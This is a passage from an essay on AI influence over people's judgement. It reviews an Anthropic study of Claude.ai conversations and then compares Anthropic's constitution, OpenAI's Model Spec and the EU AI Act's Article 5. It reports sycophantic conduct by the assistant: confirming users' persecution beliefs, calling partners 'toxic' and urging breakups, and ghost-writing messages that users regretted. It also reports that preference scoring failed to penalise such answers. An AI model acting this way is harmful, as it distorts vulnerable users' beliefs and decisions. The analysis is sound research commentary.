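In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that an assistant was taking over people's judgement. They studied 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, so the company was examining its own product.

They say an interaction disempowers someone to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less true to their own values, or their actions a worse fit with those values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could lead the person to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland when it is home to endangered species. It could leave the facts alone but pressure the person, without their noticing, into believing that economic needs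 should come first. Or the person could still value the forest but, short of time, ask the assistant to write a public comment and send a draft that misstates their position.

This scheme has a category for beliefs but none for reasoning. Losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to see the facts, judge what matters or act accordingly, so forgetting how to navigate by the stars doesn't count. The scheme measures judgements and actions against the person's own values, but it has no rule for cases where those values have changed, which was the difficulty with Alice and her fast food.

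Someone's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgements and actions, they measured how far the user left these to the assistant. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation in which the user says "I only trust your ethical guidance" is rated severe for value judgements, even if the guidance is sound.

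The ratings are rough. More than 95% were within one step of a human's rating on a four-step scale, but this measure counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". The first model also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

| What the assistant might distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Approval where there was potential | Approval where there were signs it happened |
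|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% | Above average | Well below average |

The approval figures come from a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They cover both moderate and severe potential.

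Severe cases are rare, but at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance because of a mental health crisis. Distortion was more likely among vulnerable users, and among those who were attached to the assistant, relied on it or treated it as an authority.

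Problems were concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. The average over all conversations is therefore a poor measure of the risk to someone asking whether to leave a partner.

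In some conversations, the assistant confirmed users' beliefs that a network of relatives, colleagues and officials was persecuting them. It rarely invented claims outright, and its usual fault was to agree emphatically with what the user already suspected. In other conversations, it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave. It also wrote romantic messages word for word, with instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours" before sending.

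Users usually asked for this help and seldom pushed back, so these cases differ from the covert nudges that most of the philosophical debate concerns. But in doing what users asked, the assistant often gave a verdict when it could have helped them reach their own.

### Regret, approval and consent

Some people who sent messages the assistant had drafted soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept them, even after ending relationships or losing money.

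That difference helps to explain the ratings in the table. Approval was low when people recognised that an action or a judgement wasn't their own, and high when they had adopted a falsehood without realising it. A thumbs-up may therefore mean only that the user hasn't noticed a problem. A company that used ratings to look for wrongful influence would tend to miss the cases users hadn't noticed themselves.

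The study could not observe what happened after a conversation ended. Someone who sent a message, lost a friend and never told the assistant would not appear in the count, so the rates in the third column are probably too low. For the same reason, finding no distorted value judgements doesn't show that there were none. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could not see a person's values drift over months. They also could not compare what people did with what they would have done without the assistant, and Claude's users may differ from other people.

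The ratings are also limited because only some users leave them and each one applies to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated an answer that asked what they valued. Above-average approval might also reflect a sincere wish to hand over decisions, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, and deferring to someone is not wrong in itself.

Even a sincere thumbs-up isn't consent to influence, because the user gives it after the influence has happened and is only rating the reply. Nadia can like a reply that tells her to leave her boyfriend without having agreed to let an assistant decide what she should want from a relationship. Manzini and colleagues say valid consent requires a person who is able to decide, is free from coercion and knows the relevant facts. A thumbs-up doesn't show that the user meets any of these conditions. A company would learn more by asking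 users beforehand what kind of help they want and asking again some weeks later whether they are glad of it.

Ratings matter because companies use them in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, software that guides training by scoring answers the way people would. They gave it up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts. The answers it scored highest were about as likely to be disempowering as the rest, so it didn't discourage such answers, even though Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

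Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. New models may have contributed, but so may changes in who leaves ratings or how freely people confide.

### The rules Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic's constitution mainly regulates how Claude influences people. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency, and it may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic treats that as a sign that something has gone wrong. These rules apply equally whether the argument is about tonight's dinner or what matters in life.

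The constitution is stricter about reasoning in one respect, which is that Claude should encourage independent thinking. But reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so someone who wants working code doesn't have to learn programming. By that standard, Nadia may leave the monthly sums to the assistant. Endorsement on reflection isn't the same as permission, though, and Claude would usually have to guess whether the person would give it.

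Businesses that build products on Claude can adjust much of its behaviour, but they may not turn it against their own users. A food company, for example, may not have it invent urgency by saying that the noodles are about to sell out when they aren't. Anthropic says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution. The conversations in the study date from the month before Anthropic published the constitution, so they don't show how well Claude follows it.

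OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec likewise barred the assistant from steering users to pursue an agenda of its own, whether by manipulation, by hiding relevant facts or by stressing some viewpoints over others. The rule covers influence on actions, goals and reasoning, and whether the influence is allowed depends on its method and purpose. Some rules in the document are fixed, while others are defaults that users or developers can change. A user who changes a default has given a kind of consent, but when a developer changes it, the user may never find out.

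OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026 with one organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation and human agency, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. That is a serious gap for goal-level influence, because the difficult cases are the disputed ones. For example, a general commitment to human agency doesn't settle how often an assistant may mention Nadia's heart, though everyone agrees that it shouldn't frighten her into eating lettuce.

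In describing its approach, OpenAI shows some reluctance to choose goals for people. It wants its models to follow instructions within set limits, because training them to follow only the instructions it considers good for society would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The passage is about which instructions a model should follow, not how it may persuade, but the same worry applies to a company whose assistant encourages millions of people to value health over pleasure.

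### What European law prohibits

Unlike the rules companies write for themselves and can rewrite, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has the force of law. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

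A second prohibition covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Neither prohibition makes a general exception for people who consent. But the Act's introductory text says that the rules shouldn't affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy with the patient's explicit consent, and that ordinary lawful advertising isn't manipulative in itself.

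Whether Article 5 applies therefore depends on the method, its effect on what people decide and do, and the harm. This is much narrower than the moral view that manipulation wrongs people even when they benefit. If an assistant made the noodles page load slowly until Nadia gave up, it would wrong her, but losing a bowl of noodles is not significant harm. Article 5 probably wouldn't cover slipping stories about heart attacks into conversation when she is tired either, if she ended up healthier. Other laws, such as consumer protection law, might still apply.

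Changes to goals are the hardest to fit into the Article. If an assistant reassures Alice until she stops worrying about her health, she may order fast food every day. The harm could be significant, and she would not have made these decisions without the assistant. But she fully understands the risks and acts on what she now wants, so a regulator would have to show that changing what she cared about had impaired her ability to make an informed decision.
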